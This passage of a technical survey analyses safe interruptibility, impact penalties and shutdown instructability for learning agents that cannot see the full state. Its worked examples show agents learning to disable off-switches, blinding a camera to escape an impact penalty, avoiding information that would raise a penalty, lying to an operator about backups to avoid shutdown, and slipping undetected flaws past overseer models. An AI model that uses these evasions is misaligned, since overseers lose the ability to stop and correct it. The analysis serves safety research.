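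Orseau and Armstrong also prove a result for an agent that remembers its whole history and doesn't need its environment to be an MDP. The agent goes through a list of all computable deterministic environments and follows the best policy for the first one that fits its history, occasionally exploring at random in short bursts. With θₜ = 1 − 1/log(t + 1), it is safely interruptible in the weaker sense that its shortfall from the best policy, averaged over time, tends to zero. It may keep making mistakes, but ever more rarely.

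No computer could run this agent, but it shows that intelligence alone doesn't rule out safe interruptibility. For states that look alike, the restriction to deterministic environments matters more. In such environments, the history and the right entry on the list together determine what each action will lead to, so situations with different consequences can't stay indistinguishable forever. The theorem doesn't cover a hidden state that is drawn at random each time.

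### Two states that look the same

A calculation made for this report shows what can go wrong in that case. In each round, the world is in one of two equally likely states, which look the same to the learner. An action gives a reward of +1 in the good state and −3 in the bad one. Its true expected value is 0.5 × 1 − 0.5 × 3 = −1, so the agent should do nothing, which gives a reward of 0. A human who can see the state blocks the action in nine out of ten bad cases by making the agent do nothing.

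The learner updates its estimate for the action only when the action goes through. If it tries the action 100 times, the action goes through in about 50 good rounds and 5 bad ones. The estimate settles at

(50 × 1 − 5 × 3) / 55 ≈ +0.64

The agent learns to prefer the harmful action, even if it uses Q-learning. While the human is watching, this does little harm because she blocks most of the bad cases, and the average payoff is 0.35 per round. Once she leaves, the average payoff falls to −1, although safe interruptibility was supposed to guarantee good behaviour after she leaves.

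The error grows as the human blocks more of the bad cases, as it does under utility indifference. If she blocks half of them, the estimate is −0.33, and the agent still learns to do nothing. The estimate turns positive once she blocks more than two thirds, and reaches +1 if she blocks them all. If she blocked rounds at random, the estimate would stay at −1, because the bias comes from the link between her decision and the hidden state.

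The problem remains even if the agent can see whether the button has been pressed. It then keeps separate estimates of the action's value for rounds with and without a press. It learns from the presses it ignores that the value is −3 after a press, and it estimates +0.64 without one. Both estimates are correct while the supervisor is watching. After she leaves, the button is never pressed, so the agent takes the action every time.

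### Why the limit depends on how the agent was trained

Theorists have known since the 1990s that Q-learning behaves this way when different hidden states produce the same observation, which is called state aliasing. Singh, Jaakkola and Jordan (1994), in *Learning Without State-Estimation in Partially Observable Markovian Decision Processes*, treat the observation x as if it were the state, and train with a fixed policy that gives every action some chance in every state. They prove that Q-learning then converges to the solution of

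Q(x, a) = Σₛ P(s | x, a) [R(s, a) + γ Σₓ′ P(x′ | s, a) maxₐ′ Q(x′, a′)]

Here P(s | x, a) is how often the hidden state is s when the agent observes x and takes action a during training. In the example, this probability is 10/11 for the good state and 1/11 for the bad one, which gives +0.64. In an MDP, the observation determines the state, so these weights are 0 or 1 and the training policy has no effect on the limit. The proof that Q-learning is safely interruptible relies on this.

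Sinha, Geist and Mahajan (2024), in *Periodic agent-state based Q-learning for POMDPs*, prove a more general convergence theorem for agents that keep a summary z of their history. In their proof, the training policy chooses actions from z alone, so the action gives no further information about the hidden state s, and P(s | z, a) reduces to P(s | z). This step fails if a human with private information about s influences which action is taken.

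Even when the step holds, the limit depends on the training policy, because the policy affects how often the agent meets each hidden state. Interruptions can therefore bias the learner even if the human sees only what the agent sees. Suppose a robot going straight down a corridor ends up in either of two identical-looking rooms with equal probability, and the action from the example pays +1 in one room and −3 in the other. A supervisor stops the robot in the corridor and sends it by another route, so that nine in ten of its visits are to the good room. This raises the estimate from −1 to 0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 3 = +0.6. If the robot later goes straight without interruption, the action is worth −1 on average again.

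Statisticians call the version with private information unobserved confounding. The average reward that followed an action in past data can be misleading if whoever chose the action knew something the data leave out, as *Transportable Offline Reinforcement Learning in Presence of Unmeasured Confounding* (2026) explains. An agent that learns from its own actions normally avoids this problem. *Why Online Reinforcement Learning is Causal* (2024) points out that a program's interface defines its inputs, so a learner with access to the program that chose the actions knows what could have caused them. When a human overrides the agent, confounding returns because the learner has no access to the human's reasons.

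### Remedies and when they fail

Discarding the interrupted rounds, the obvious remedy, doesn't change the estimate in the example, because it already came from the 55 rounds in which the action went through. Keeping the blocked rounds and counting each as a payoff of 0 for the action the agent tried gives an estimate of 0.35, which is still positive.

Deleting data can create a bias even when no states are hidden. In an example from *Removing interrupted histories doesn't debias*, the better of two routes is worth 1/2 and the worse one 1/3, before discounting. The worse route sometimes passes through a state where people interrupt the agent, and they delete every episode with an interruption. In the remaining episodes, the worse route is worth 2/3, so the agent learns to take it and is interrupted more often.

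Giving the agent a memory works if the past reveals the hidden state. In one of Sinha and colleagues' examples, the best fixed rule that looks only at the current observation earns about 4, while an agent that keeps track of where it is earns 10. *Convergence of Finite Memory Q-Learning for POMDPs* (2021) bounds the error of an agent that remembers a fixed number of recent steps. The bounds depend on the length of the memory and on how quickly the agent's initial belief stops affecting its current one.

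In the two-state example, suppose the agent remembers a cue that indicated the hidden state correctly with probability m. After a "bad" cue, the action goes through with a weight of 1 − m for the good state and 0.1m for the bad one, so the estimate is negative only if 1 − m is less than 0.3m, which requires m to be above about 77%. With a weaker cue, the agent still learns to take the action after a "bad" cue. A longer memory doesn't help if nothing in the agent's past gives information about the hidden state.

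The human could also record why she intervened. If she notes that a blocked action would have had a payoff of −3, the learner can fill in the missing payoffs and recover the true value of −1, provided she is right about what would have happened. Alternatively, suppose she presses the button in every bad case and the agent deliberately ignores one press in ten, chosen at random. If the learner counts each round with an ignored press ten times, its estimate is again −1. But the agent has to take the harmful action to get this data, and as θₜ rises towards 1, the estimate depends on fewer rounds, each with a larger weight.

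Real people's reasons for intervening may be hard to record. In *Q-OIL* (Teegavarapu, Poddar and colleagues, 2026), eight people supervised a simulated robot in three manipulation tasks. The quality of the robot's current action was nearly the same whether or not people intervened, but a lack of progress over the preceding steps did predict intervention. A log of the state at the moment of intervention would therefore miss the reason, and the recent past would be a new hidden variable for a learner that saw only the current state. The learner can't safely infer the reason from the correction either, because people's corrections were often poor.

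Zhang and Bareinboim (2022), in *Can Humans Be out of the Loop?*, suggest giving the agent the human's intended action as an input. In their simulation, a physician chooses treatments using a patient's mood and economic circumstances, which privacy rules hide from the agent. The agent does no better than choosing at random, even though it knows exactly how the treatments work, and the physician does worse than random. An agent that sees what the physician intends, and can then choose differently, does better than either. They also prove that an agent loses nothing without the human's input if the human's decisions depend only on things the agent also observes.

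*An Introduction to Causal Reinforcement Learning* (2026) concludes that people should stay involved for as long as they have information about the task, even after the agent has finished learning. In the two-state example, an agent earns 0.35 per round by following the human's advice and at most 0 alone. This remedy is sensible, but it gives up the original aim of an agent that behaves well once the interruptions end.

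### Several learners

When several agents learn together, each may adapt to interruptions of the others. *Dynamic Safe Interruptibility for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (El Mhamdi, Guerraoui and colleagues, 2017) describes two self-driving cars on a narrow road. Adam, in the front car, often takes over and brakes, which slows both cars, but he is afraid to brake when Bob's car is close behind. Although Bob never interrupts his own car, it learns to tailgate because that stops Adam from braking. Adam's car still obeys him completely, but he no longer dares to brake when the road is snowy.

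The best policy for one agent depends on what the others do, so El Mhamdi and colleagues don't require optimality. They require that the agents keep exploring, and that the distribution of an agent's next update, given the current estimates, the state and the action, does not depend on θ. They assume that every agent observes the full state. Q-learners meet these requirements if they also observe everyone's actions, but not if they see only their own, because the others' actions are then a hidden state to each of them.

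They prove the failure with a game in which two agents, A and B, each choose 0 or 1 and both earn 1 if their choices match. For example, if B prefers 1 but picks at random 20% of the time, A earns 0.1 on average by choosing 0. If people force B to choose 1 in 90% of rounds, that average falls to 0.01, so A learns a different value for the same choice.

The remedy is to delete every step in which anyone was interrupted, which requires telling each agent when *any* agent has been interrupted. El Mhamdi and colleagues consider this realistic, since the signal could arrive the same way as the reward. That seems fair for robots in one warehouse but less so for cars from competing manufacturers. The signal also has to be reliable. If one report in ten goes missing in the game above, then out of every hundred rounds A keeps the 10 uninterrupted ones and 9 in which B was forced to choose 1. Its estimate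 for choosing 0 is about 0.05, half the correct value.

In their model, deleting single interrupted steps, unlike deleting whole episodes, introduces no bias, because the chance of an interruption depends only on things every agent observes. If Adam braked because of ice that the cars' sensors couldn't detect, deleting those steps would leave mostly dry stretches in the data, and Bob's car would learn that driving fast is safer than it is.

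### Designs that need the agent not to notice

Riedl and Harrison (2017), in *Enter the Matrix*, propose hiding the interruption from the agent. When someone presses the interrupt button, software redirects the agent's sensors and controls to a simulation, where the agent keeps working and earning reward while the operator steers the real machine to safety.

In the gridworld, the agent earns 10 for each step on a goal square and loses 1 for each step elsewhere. A simulated human regularly passes a button, and a press moves the agent away from the goal. With an ordinary button, a Q-learning agent learned to disable it first and earned 9,945 per trial. With the redirecting button, the agent left it alone and earned 9,967, the maximum.

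The first agent probably disabled the button because it treated the operator's steering as something that happened to it after its own actions. If so, the theorem about Q-learning does not apply, because it requires the learner to record the action that was actually carried out. Langlois and Everitt explain that a Q-learner that records its intended action instead treats the override as part of how the world works, and learns to avoid it.

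Returning the agent from the simulation to reality is the hardest part, because the real machine may now be far from its task. Riedl and Harrison run two copies of the agent. One keeps learning in the simulation while the other, which can't learn, steers the real machine back to its task. They merge the copies once the machine is back. In a variant of the gridworld without this step, the agent lost reward on the way back and learned to disable the button every time.

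The simulation also has to be as rewarding as reality. If the task is harder in the simulation, the agent may learn to avoid the button, and if it is easier, the agent may learn to get itself interrupted. Riedl and Harrison say they can offer no guarantee for an agent that can inspect and modify the code that redirects its sensors.

In their trial with the redirecting button, the real machine spent 263 steps away from its goal or returning to it. An agent that noticed the switch and counted only real reward would lose 11 on each of those steps, or about 2,900 in all. It would lose only 22 by disabling the button, so it might do that instead.

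An agent that can tell simulation from reality may also behave differently in each. In another of Langlois and Everitt's experiments, a supervisor tests the agent's policy in a simulation before letting it do a real task, and aborts the task if the simulated agent exploits a flaw in the reward function. The evolution strategy learned to do the simulated task as intended and exploit the flaw in the real one. Q-learning exploited the flaw in both, so the supervisor caught it every time. Langlois and Everitt prefer the agent that gets caught, because the supervisor can learn from its failures that the reward function is wrong.

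## Impact measures when side effects go unseen

Correcting a flawed reward function doesn't undo what the agent has already done. If a factory robot breaks an expensive machine because its reward function doesn't account for machines, fixing the function won't repair the machine. Impact measures are meant to limit such damage in advance. They penalise the agent for changing the world relative to a baseline, such as doing nothing, so nobody has to list every possible harm or press a shutdown button in time. But the agent calculates the penalty, so the penalty covers only changes the agent can see or predict.

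### Relative reachability and attainable utility

Most proposals share a form that Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, set out. The agent's reward at each step is

r(s, a) − β × d(new state, baseline state)

Here r is the reward for the task, d measures how far the new state is from the baseline state, and β is the weight on the penalty. The penalty should be large enough to stop the agent from walking through a vase to save a few steps, but small enough that the agent will still break eggs when the task is to make an omelette.

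Their own measure, relative reachability, counts the options that an action destroys. Let R(x; y) be 1 if x and y are the same state, a little less if the agent can get from x to y quickly, and 0 if it can never get there. With |S| for the number of states, the penalty is

d = (1/|S|) × Σ_y max(R(baseline; y) − R(new; y), 0)

Krakovna and colleagues tested relative reachability on a puzzle from *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017), in which a box blocks the agent's way to a goal. The shortest route pushes the box permanently into a corner, and a slightly longer one leaves it where the agent can still move it. The agent's reward does not depend on the box, but a hidden score deducts 10 points for cornering it. An agent with no penalty took the short route. An agent with a simpler penalty for making the baseline state hard to reach also took it, because either push incurred the maximum penalty. The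 agent with relative reachability took the longer route, because cornering the box puts more states out of reach.

Attainable utility preservation, or AUP, comes from Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*. The designer supplies some auxiliary reward functions, which can be random. Qᵢ(s, a) is the most the agent could expect to score on the i-th function after taking action a, and ∅ stands for doing nothing:

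penalty(s, a) = Σᵢ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅)|

The agent's reward is R(s, a) − λ × penalty(s, a) / Σᵢ Qᵢ(s, ∅), where λ has the same role as β. The idea is that an action affecting many unrelated goals probably also affects the one the designers should have written down. In the box puzzle, five random functions were enough to make the agent spare the box.

AUP penalises gains in auxiliary values as well as losses. An agent about to be switched off can raise its auxiliary values by disabling the switch, and a penalty on losses alone would permit that. In an off-switch gridworld with inaction as the baseline, Krakovna and colleagues found that agents penalised only for losses disabled the switch, while agents penalised for any change left it alone.

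These early results come from very small worlds. *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (2020) later applied AUP to larger ones, using a single random auxiliary function.

### What the agent has to know

To calculate either penalty, an agent needs the current state, a model of what its actions do, the baseline outcome, and the reachabilities or auxiliary values. Both papers assume an MDP, so the agent observes the state perfectly. Krakovna and colleagues also used a perfect model of the environment to predict the result of doing nothing, and Turner and colleagues did the same for the agents that planned ahead.

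Once the agent has acted, nobody can observe what would have happened otherwise, so the baseline outcome has to be predicted. The choice of baseline determines what the agent must predict. The starting state is the easiest baseline to know, but it makes the agent resist changes it didn't cause. In one of Krakovna and colleagues' gridworlds, an agent with this baseline took a dish of sushi off a conveyor belt before a hungry customer could eat it. If the baseline is what would have happened had the agent never acted, the agent may undo its own work. One agent with that baseline collected its reward for saving a vase from the end of a belt, then put the vase back to break.

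Turner and colleagues avoid both problems by comparing each action with doing nothing for just that step, but this can miss delayed effects. Suppose the only auxiliary function gives a reward of 1 for every step the agent stays on, and shutdown comes two steps after the agent could first disable the switch. The one-step comparison penalises disabling it by only 1, because an agent that does nothing now can still disable it at the next step. The difference between disabling the switch and actually being shut down is 1/(1 − γ), or 250 at the discount factor in their experiments. The version of AUP without a model to look ahead failed the off-switch test for this reason.

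Looking ahead doesn't prevent every side effect either. *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of an agent that opens the front door to go shopping. The wind will knock over a vase unless the agent closes the door behind it. The agent incurs the penalty for the vase when it opens the door. After that, the broken vase counts as what would happen anyway, so the agent has no reason to close the door.

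Schimpf and Fluri argue that none of these methods is ready for the real world, partly because the methods assume a fully observable environment and partly because errors accumulate over long predictions. They concede that AUP might not need full observability, since an agent can learn a value function without seeing the full state. But the agent has to learn the auxiliary values by exploring, so it has no reliable penalty when it first enters a new environment.

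### A vase under a sheet

An object the agent has never seen may add nothing to the penalty. In Krakovna and colleagues' implementation, the agent estimates reachability from its own experience and initially treats every state as unreachable from every other. A state it has never encountered therefore has a reachability of 0 from both the baseline and the new state, so losing it adds nothing to the penalty, however large the penalty's weight β is.

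An agent that suspects the object exists does better. Suppose a shortcut through an attic is worth 1, and breaking a vase hidden under a sheet would bring a penalty of 10. An agent that puts the chance of a vase at 5% expects a penalty of 0.5 and takes the shortcut. That is reasonable if 5% is right, but if the true chance is 50%, the expected penalty is 5 and the agent should have gone around.

The problem is worse when the agent's model doesn't represent vases at all. Saisubramanian, Zilberstein and Kamar (2020), in *Avoiding Negative Side Effects due to Incomplete Knowledge of AI Systems*, consider such gaps inevitable in complex settings, whether people write the model or a machine learns it. An impact measure is supposed to protect things the designers forgot to mention, but it can't do so if the agent's model also leaves them out.

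### A valve in an unknown position

Even if the model includes everything, an agent that can't see the state has to combine the penalties for all the states it thinks possible. *Low-impact agency* (Naiff and Goel, 2023) reviews two kinds of formula for this. One takes the average size of the change, E|v(a) − v(∅)|, where v is the value of some feature or goal. The other takes the size of the change in the average, |E[v(a)] − E[v(∅)]|, which can be much smaller.

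A valve is hidden behind a panel, and the agent thinks it is equally likely to be open or closed. A switch that works only once, and only now, toggles the valve. An auxiliary function equals 1 if the valve ends up open and 0 if closed.

| Valve at the start | Value if the agent does nothing | Value if it throws the switch | Size of the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Closed | 0 | 1 | 1 |
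| Average | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |

The switch always moves the valve, and the average size of the change is 1. But the average value is 0.5 with or without the switch, so a penalty on the change in the average is 0. Adding more auxiliary functions of the valve's position doesn't help, because a function that gives the two positions values u and w has an average of (u + w)/2 either way.

AUP belongs to the second kind if we replace states with beliefs, because its Q-values are already averages. (Nayebi uses a belief-based penalty in a design that the next section describes.) The penalty then depends on what the agent knows. If the agent is 90% sure that the valve is open, throwing the switch changes the average value from 0.9 to 0.1, for a penalty of 0.8. If it is certain, the penalty is 1. An agent that would gain from throwing the switch therefore does better if it doesn't look behind the panel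 first.

*Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects* (Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans, 2021) explains that impact penalties assume people have already arranged the world to suit themselves. If an engineer set the valve deliberately, throwing the switch undoes her choice whichever position she chose. The penalty should then be above zero, even if the agent has no idea which position is better and so considers the switch as likely to help as to harm. For the penalty to remain above zero after averaging, an auxiliary function has to depend on where she left the valve as well as where it is now.

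### What it costs to count every change

The average size of the change gives the right answer for the valve, but it also includes changes that nobody cares about. Suppose an agent walks across a yard and disturbs 100 leaves, each of which is equally likely to blow left or right whether or not the agent disturbs it. About half of them end up on a different side than they otherwise would. The penalty includes about 50 changes for the leaves and one for the valve, so if the designer sets β low enough for the agent to cross the yard, the penalty for throwing the switch is almost zero. The leaves would add nothing to a penalty on the change in the average.

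Lindner and colleagues describe this dilemma for environments where small disturbances grow, such as the weather. A strong penalty makes the agent do nothing, while a weak one may let it cause real damage. They add that the problem gets worse as agents get better at predicting detailed consequences. Naiff and Goel conclude that a measure should count only predictable impact. This removes the penalty for the leaves, but it can also remove the penalty for the valve, since the agent can't predict which way the valve will move.

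Counting every change also requires a more detailed model, because the agent has to compare what happened with what would have happened in the *same* hidden state if it had done nothing. If it instead compares two independent predictions, a coin that someone tosses in another building counts as changed half the time, even though the agent didn't affect it.

A designer could reduce the problem by giving more weight to features that people care about, so that a valve counts for more than a leaf. But the designer would then have to do some of the work of listing what matters, which impact measures were meant to avoid.

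### When looking counts as impact

A penalty calculated from the agent's beliefs can also count learning as a side effect. Suppose the valve example has a second auxiliary function, worth 1 if the agent correctly reports the valve's position. The agent can expect 0.5 without looking and 1 after looking. Looking behind the panel therefore brings a penalty of 0.5, although it changes only what the agent knows. Throwing the switch without looking still brings a penalty of 0.

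A penalty that counted only losses would not apply to learning, since knowledge makes more goals attainable. But in the off-switch gridworld, agents with that kind of penalty disabled the switch. Designers would need a way to separate gains in knowledge from gains in power, and the formulas above don't provide one. The distinction isn't always clear, because learning a password, for example, increases both knowledge and power.

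If the penalty depends on what a sensor records, the agent can also reduce it by interfering with the sensor. Suppose a camera watches a room, and the penalty compares its pictures with those it would have taken if the agent had done nothing. Smashing through a vase saves the agent 3, and a picture of the broken vase brings a penalty of 10. The agent can first put a photograph of the tidy room in front of the lens, which takes effort worth 1. The pictures then stay the same, so the agent avoids the penalty and has a net gain of 2.

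*Towards a New Impact Measure* opens by requiring that a measure capture "so much variance that there is no clever strategy" for evading it, which would rule this out. A measure based on one camera clearly fails that requirement. One that uses the agent's whole model of the world is harder to evade, because the model includes the fact that the agent broke the vase. But the agent might then have a reason to alter the model. Naiff and Goel assume in a footnote that it won't, and compare the problem to an agent tampering with its own reward.

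### Changing what people know

Some side effects change what people believe about the physical world but leave the world itself almost as it was. *Epistemic Side Effects* (Klassen, Alamdari and McIlraith, 2023) defines an epistemic side effect as a change in someone's knowledge or beliefs that the agent's objective didn't ask for. An agent can cause false beliefs by saying something untrue, or by secretly changing something that people had been right about. It can also cause ignorance, for example by putting things where nobody will find them. Even a true belief can do harm. In one of the paper's examples, Bob thinks the mall is closed. His assistant correctly tells him it is open, so he goes there during a pandemic and catches the disease.

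They propose rewarding a robot for leaving a human in a good position to pursue her own goals. Their model has the robot finish its task before the human acts. When the robot finishes in state s, it receives an extra reward proportional to

E[V(h, s)]

where h is everything the human has observed and V is the total reward she can expect from then on. The average is over the goals and habits that the robot thinks she may have. V needs both inputs, because the state determines what her actions will do, while her observations determine which actions she will choose. An ordinary value function V(s) would treat her as if she could see the state.

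Klassen and colleagues tested this in a simulated kitchen, where the human can't see inside closed cupboards or watch the robot work. They compared it with an ordinary robot and with one that considers the human's interests but assumes she sees everything. The table shows how much worse off she was in each case:

| What could go wrong | Ordinary robot | Robot that assumes she sees everything | Robot that considers what she has seen |
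|---|---|---|---|
| She wants dishes, which may have moved | −7 | 0 | 0 |
| She wants utensils, which may have moved | 0 | −1 | 0 |
| She wants dishes and checks only one cupboard | Can't finish | 0 | 0 |
| A wet-floor sign may have fallen over | −10 | −10 | 0 |
| An open cupboard may reveal expired food | −8 | −8 | 0 |

The fallen sign is the clearest example of why the human's observations matter. Knocking over a sign is a small physical change, and someone who could see that the floor was wet wouldn't need the sign. The second robot therefore walks over it, and the human slips.

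The robot that did best spent 4 extra steps putting the dishes and utensils back where they came from. Leaving everything in the nearest cupboard would have made the human take 7 extra steps if she wanted dishes and none if she wanted utensils, or 3.5 on average. The robot put things back because the researchers gave her interests about four times the weight of its own. With equal weights, it would have done better to leave everything in the nearest cupboard.

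The robot in these experiments sees everything, and the researchers wrote the human's possible policies by hand. The proposal doesn't directly penalize false beliefs, as Klassen and colleagues point out, so the robot avoids misleading the human only if being misled would make her do worse. The human also acts only after the robot has finished, so the model can't represent an operator who fails to stop the robot because it hid something from her.

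### Side effects as uncertainty about the goal

*Formalizing the Problem of Side Effect Regularization* (Turner, Saxena and Tadepalli, 2022) explains why an agent should preserve options. The agent doesn't know its true reward function, but a human will reveal it later. Until then, the best policy balances the average reward over the functions the agent considers possible against its ability to do well on the one the human reveals.

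If the human reveals the function with probability p at each step, the agent should act before then as though its reward in state s were

(1 − p) × E[R(s)] + p × E[V*(s)]

with a discount factor of (1 − p)γ. Here V*(s) is the most it could score from s once it knows the true function.

Suppose an irreversible change is equally likely to be worth +3 or −1 per step from then on, and leaving things alone is worth 0. With γ = 0.9, the change is worth 30 or −10 in total, and 10 on average, so an agent that would never learn which value is correct should make it. An agent that has just learned the value and hasn't yet made the change can make it at the next step in the good case, which is worth 0.9 × 30 = 27, and leave things alone in the bad case, which is worth 0. The average is 13.5. Before the agent learns the value, leaving things alone therefore scores 13.5p and having made the change scores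 (1 − p) + 10p, so waiting is better if p is above about 22%.

This also gives the penalty's weight a meaning. Turner, Saxena and Tadepalli rewrite the formula as the average reward minus a penalty for lost future value, with a weight of p/(1 − p). The sooner a designer expects to correct the agent, the heavier the penalty should be, with no penalty if the designer expects never to correct it.

In this model, the agent is uncertain only about the goal. Both the agent and the human observe the state perfectly, and the human reveals the goal at a time that doesn't depend on the agent's actions. The agent therefore can't delay a correction by hiding the damage. In practice, people often correct a system because they notice something wrong. Turner, Saxena and Tadepalli themselves warn that an agent preserving its own options may prevent people from correcting it.

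Treating side effects as uncertainty about the goal suggests a better way to handle the valve. An agent that thought the true goal might be "leave the valve where the engineer set it" would expect to lose by throwing the switch, even if it didn't know the valve's position. Averaging over beliefs is then harmless, as long as the possible goals include this one.

### Adjusting the penalty after each violation

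Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, keep AUP's penalty but replace the auxiliary values with scores from a group of overseers. An overseer can be a small language model, a simple check or anything else that produces a number. The agent chooses the action with the highest value of

U(s, a) − λ × Σᵢ |qᵢ(s, a) − qᵢ(s, a₀)|

where U is the agent's own score for the action, qᵢ is an overseer's score, and a₀ is a cautious baseline action that they assume is harmless. After each action, they adjust λ:

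new λ = λ + η(ℓ − α)

Here ℓ is 1 if the action was a violation and 0 if it wasn't, α is the violation rate the designer will tolerate, and η is the step size. With η = 0.3 and α = 0.05, a violation raises λ by 0.285 and a clean action lowers it by 0.015, so 19 clean actions cancel one violation.

This rule bounds the violation rate because λ keeps a running count of violations above the target. Once λ reaches some level λ̄, the penalty outweighs anything the agent could gain, so it always chooses the baseline and violations stop. As a result, λ can never exceed λ̄ by more than one step. After n actions, the violation rate is therefore at most

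α + ((λ̄ − λ₀)/η + 1)/n

where λ₀ is the starting value. If λ̄ were 3 and λ₀ were 0, the bound after 300 actions would be 5% plus 11/300, or about 8.7%. The result holds even if an adversary chooses the situations that the agent faces.

Overman and Bayati tested the method on 300 real software issues. An agent built on Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote three patches for each issue, and half the time it had secret instructions to put a security flaw in the most thorough patch. Ten overseers, all running the weaker Claude Haiku 4.5, each saw the proposed patch and four random files from the project.

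| Method | Patches with a planted flaw | Issues solved |
|---|---|---|
| Always choose the least thorough patch | 0% | 12.0% |
| Target of 5% | 5.0% | 14.3% |
| Target of 10% | 9.7% | 15.3% |
| Target of 25% | 21.0% | 19.7% |
| Always choose the most thorough patch | 55.0% | 29.0% |

The violation rates are close to or below the targets, as the theorem predicts. It is less clear whether the trade is worthwhile. Compared with always choosing the least thorough patch, the method with a 5% target solved 7 more issues but let through 15 patches with planted flaws. The method did better in a text adventure game with ethical choices. With a 15% target, the violation rate fell from 21.5% to 12.7%, and the agent scored about the same as with no oversight.

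### Violations that nobody observes

The theorem covers every violation only because it assumes that someone observes each one. In the software experiment, the researchers knew which patches had planted flaws because they had arranged for them, and they adjusted λ using that knowledge, which a company using the method wouldn't have. Overman and Bayati list this as a limitation and note that in practice the true answer may come rarely or from a fallible judge.

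They prove that random errors in observing violations average out over time, and that a bounded delay adds only a temporary term. Errors biased in one direction can leave a lasting gap, and missed violations always make the rule more lenient. Suppose people detect a fraction c of violations and miss the rest at random. The method then keeps the *detected* rate near α, so the true rate can be as high as α/c. With a target of 5%, that is 10% if people catch half the violations and 25% if they catch one in five. If the agent can choose violations that nobody will detect, the rule counts each one as a clean action and lowers λ.

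The overseers can also fail to foresee a violation. The proof requires every action other than the baseline to change at least one overseer's score. If a flaw in a patch is so well hidden that every overseer scores the patch the same as the baseline, the penalty is 0 for any λ. Detecting the flaw afterwards raises λ, but this makes the agent more cautious only about actions the overseers score differently from the baseline.

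Random audits could restore the bound for violations that people would otherwise miss. If auditors thoroughly check one action in ten, chosen at random, and count each violation they find as ten, the estimate is right on average but much noisier. Under Overman and Bayati's formula for random errors, the extra term would take about 60,000 actions to fall to 5 percentage points at 95% confidence. The formula assumes the worst case, so the true error would probably shrink much faster if violations were rare. The auditors would still have to find every violation in the actions they checked, including any the agent had tried to hide. Overman and Bayati also say that a method that controls a long-run rate is poorly suited to very rare catastrophes, because even one could be unacceptable.

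## Shutdown instructability and ranked safety objectives under partial observation

An impact penalty limits the damage an agent does before anyone stops it. Carey and Everitt ask what else must hold for a human overseer to end up no worse off than if she had shut the agent down. In their model, the modeller chooses how much each party observes, so their proofs don't assume that anyone knows the state. Nayebi builds on their conditions with an agent designed to wait for its overseer regardless of what either of them can observe.

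### Obedience, vigilance and caution

In Carey and Everitt's model, the agent makes a decision, the human requests shutdown or doesn't, and the agent makes a second decision. Write x for everything the human has observed when she chooses, U for her utility, and U_off for what her utility would be if the agent shut down. They call an agent shutdown instructable if

1. it is obedient, so that it and any subagents shut down whenever she requests it;
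2. it ensures that she is vigilant, so that she requests shutdown whenever E[U_off | x] is greater than E[U | x];
3. it is cautious, meaning that E[U_off] is at least 0.

Without the caution requirement, an agent could take over a hospital's power supply and make shutdown so harmful that a vigilant human would never request it.

The proof that these conditions protect her is short. For any x, if she requests shutdown, the agent shuts down and she gets U_off. If she doesn't, vigilance means that E[U | x] is at least E[U_off | x]. Averaging over everything she might observe gives

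E[U] ≥ E[U_off] ≥ 0

where the second step is caution.

The human can be vigilant with any amount of information, but she may gain little from being vigilant. A disk operator who sees nothing allows every job and averages 2, while one who sees whether there is a backup averages 8. If erasing an only copy were worth −50 instead of −30, an operator who saw nothing would stop every job and get 0. The theorem holds in all three cases, and also for an operator who always presses stop.

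Carey and Everitt also prove that obedience and vigilance keep the human in control if she changes her mind. She is sure to do at least as well as under shutdown after any change in her preferences and behaviour that leaves her vigilant if and only if the agent was obedient and ensured vigilance before the change. Their chatbot that manipulates its user and then does the opposite of what the user asks fails this test. If the user came to care only about being obeyed, the chatbot would be worth −1 to her, compared with 0 for shutdown.

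The definition requires vigilance with probability 1, which no real person achieves. *The Law of Stop* notes that vigilance decays when people monitor a process that rarely needs intervention, and that automation bias leads them to defer to a machine even when it is wrong. The effect of these lapses depends on the stakes. An operator who sees every disk's status but misses a fraction m of the only copies averages 8 − 6m, which is always positive. If losing an only copy were worth −1,000, she would average 8 − 200m, which is negative once she misses more than 4% of them.

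### Vigilant on false evidence

Carey and Everitt write that a cautious agent that ensures vigilance can't avoid shutdown by deceiving the human or withholding information. The disk example suggests that this is too strong. Suppose the agent can see whether there is a backup but reports "backup found" for every disk, and the operator believes it. Since every disk gets that report, the job is still worth only 2 on average. Shutdown isn't better, so she counts as vigilant when she allows the job. The agent obeys her, and shutdown is harmless, so the agent is shutdown instructable. Yet by lying it avoids being stopped on the two disks in ten that have no backup, and she averages 2 instead of the 8 she would get from honest reports.

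The operator thinks each job is worth 10, and she is vigilant here only because the true average also happens to be positive. If an only copy were worth −50, the same lies would bring the average down to −2, and she would no longer be vigilant. Even then, an agent could satisfy the definition by lying about only some of the bad disks. If it lied about a fraction q of them, the jobs she allowed would contribute 8 − 10q to her average, so it could lie about up to four in five.

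Carey and Everitt concede that a shutdown-instructable agent may manipulate people if it does enough good at the same time. Their example is an agent that cures cancer while manipulating the human into giving it more computing power. The disk agent shows that such an agent can also manipulate people about shutdown.

### Which algorithms meet the conditions

Carey and Everitt examine three existing methods and add one of their own. Besides utility indifference and cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL), they study causal indifference, which Jessica Taylor proposed in 2016. A causally indifferent agent chooses the policy with the highest value of

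E[normal reward | do(no request)] + E[shutdown reward | do(request)]

Each term holds fixed whether shutdown is requested, so the agent prepares for both cases but gains nothing by changing which one happens. Unlike an agent with utility indifference, it has a reason not to build subagents that nobody can switch off.

| Method | What the agent does | What the proof assumes about the human |
|---|---|---|
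| Utility indifference | Obeys the requests she actually makes | An agent that plans as if no request will come leaves her vigilant |
| Causal indifference | Meets all three conditions | An agent that ignores its influence on her request leaves her vigilant |
| CIRL | Shuts down when it should, whether or not she asks | The agent knows her preferences and everything she has observed, and she never requests shutdown needlessly |
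| Constrained optimisation | Meets all three conditions | Designers can calculate whether she will be vigilant |

(The proofs also need some conditions on the agent and its environment, for example that obeying is possible.)

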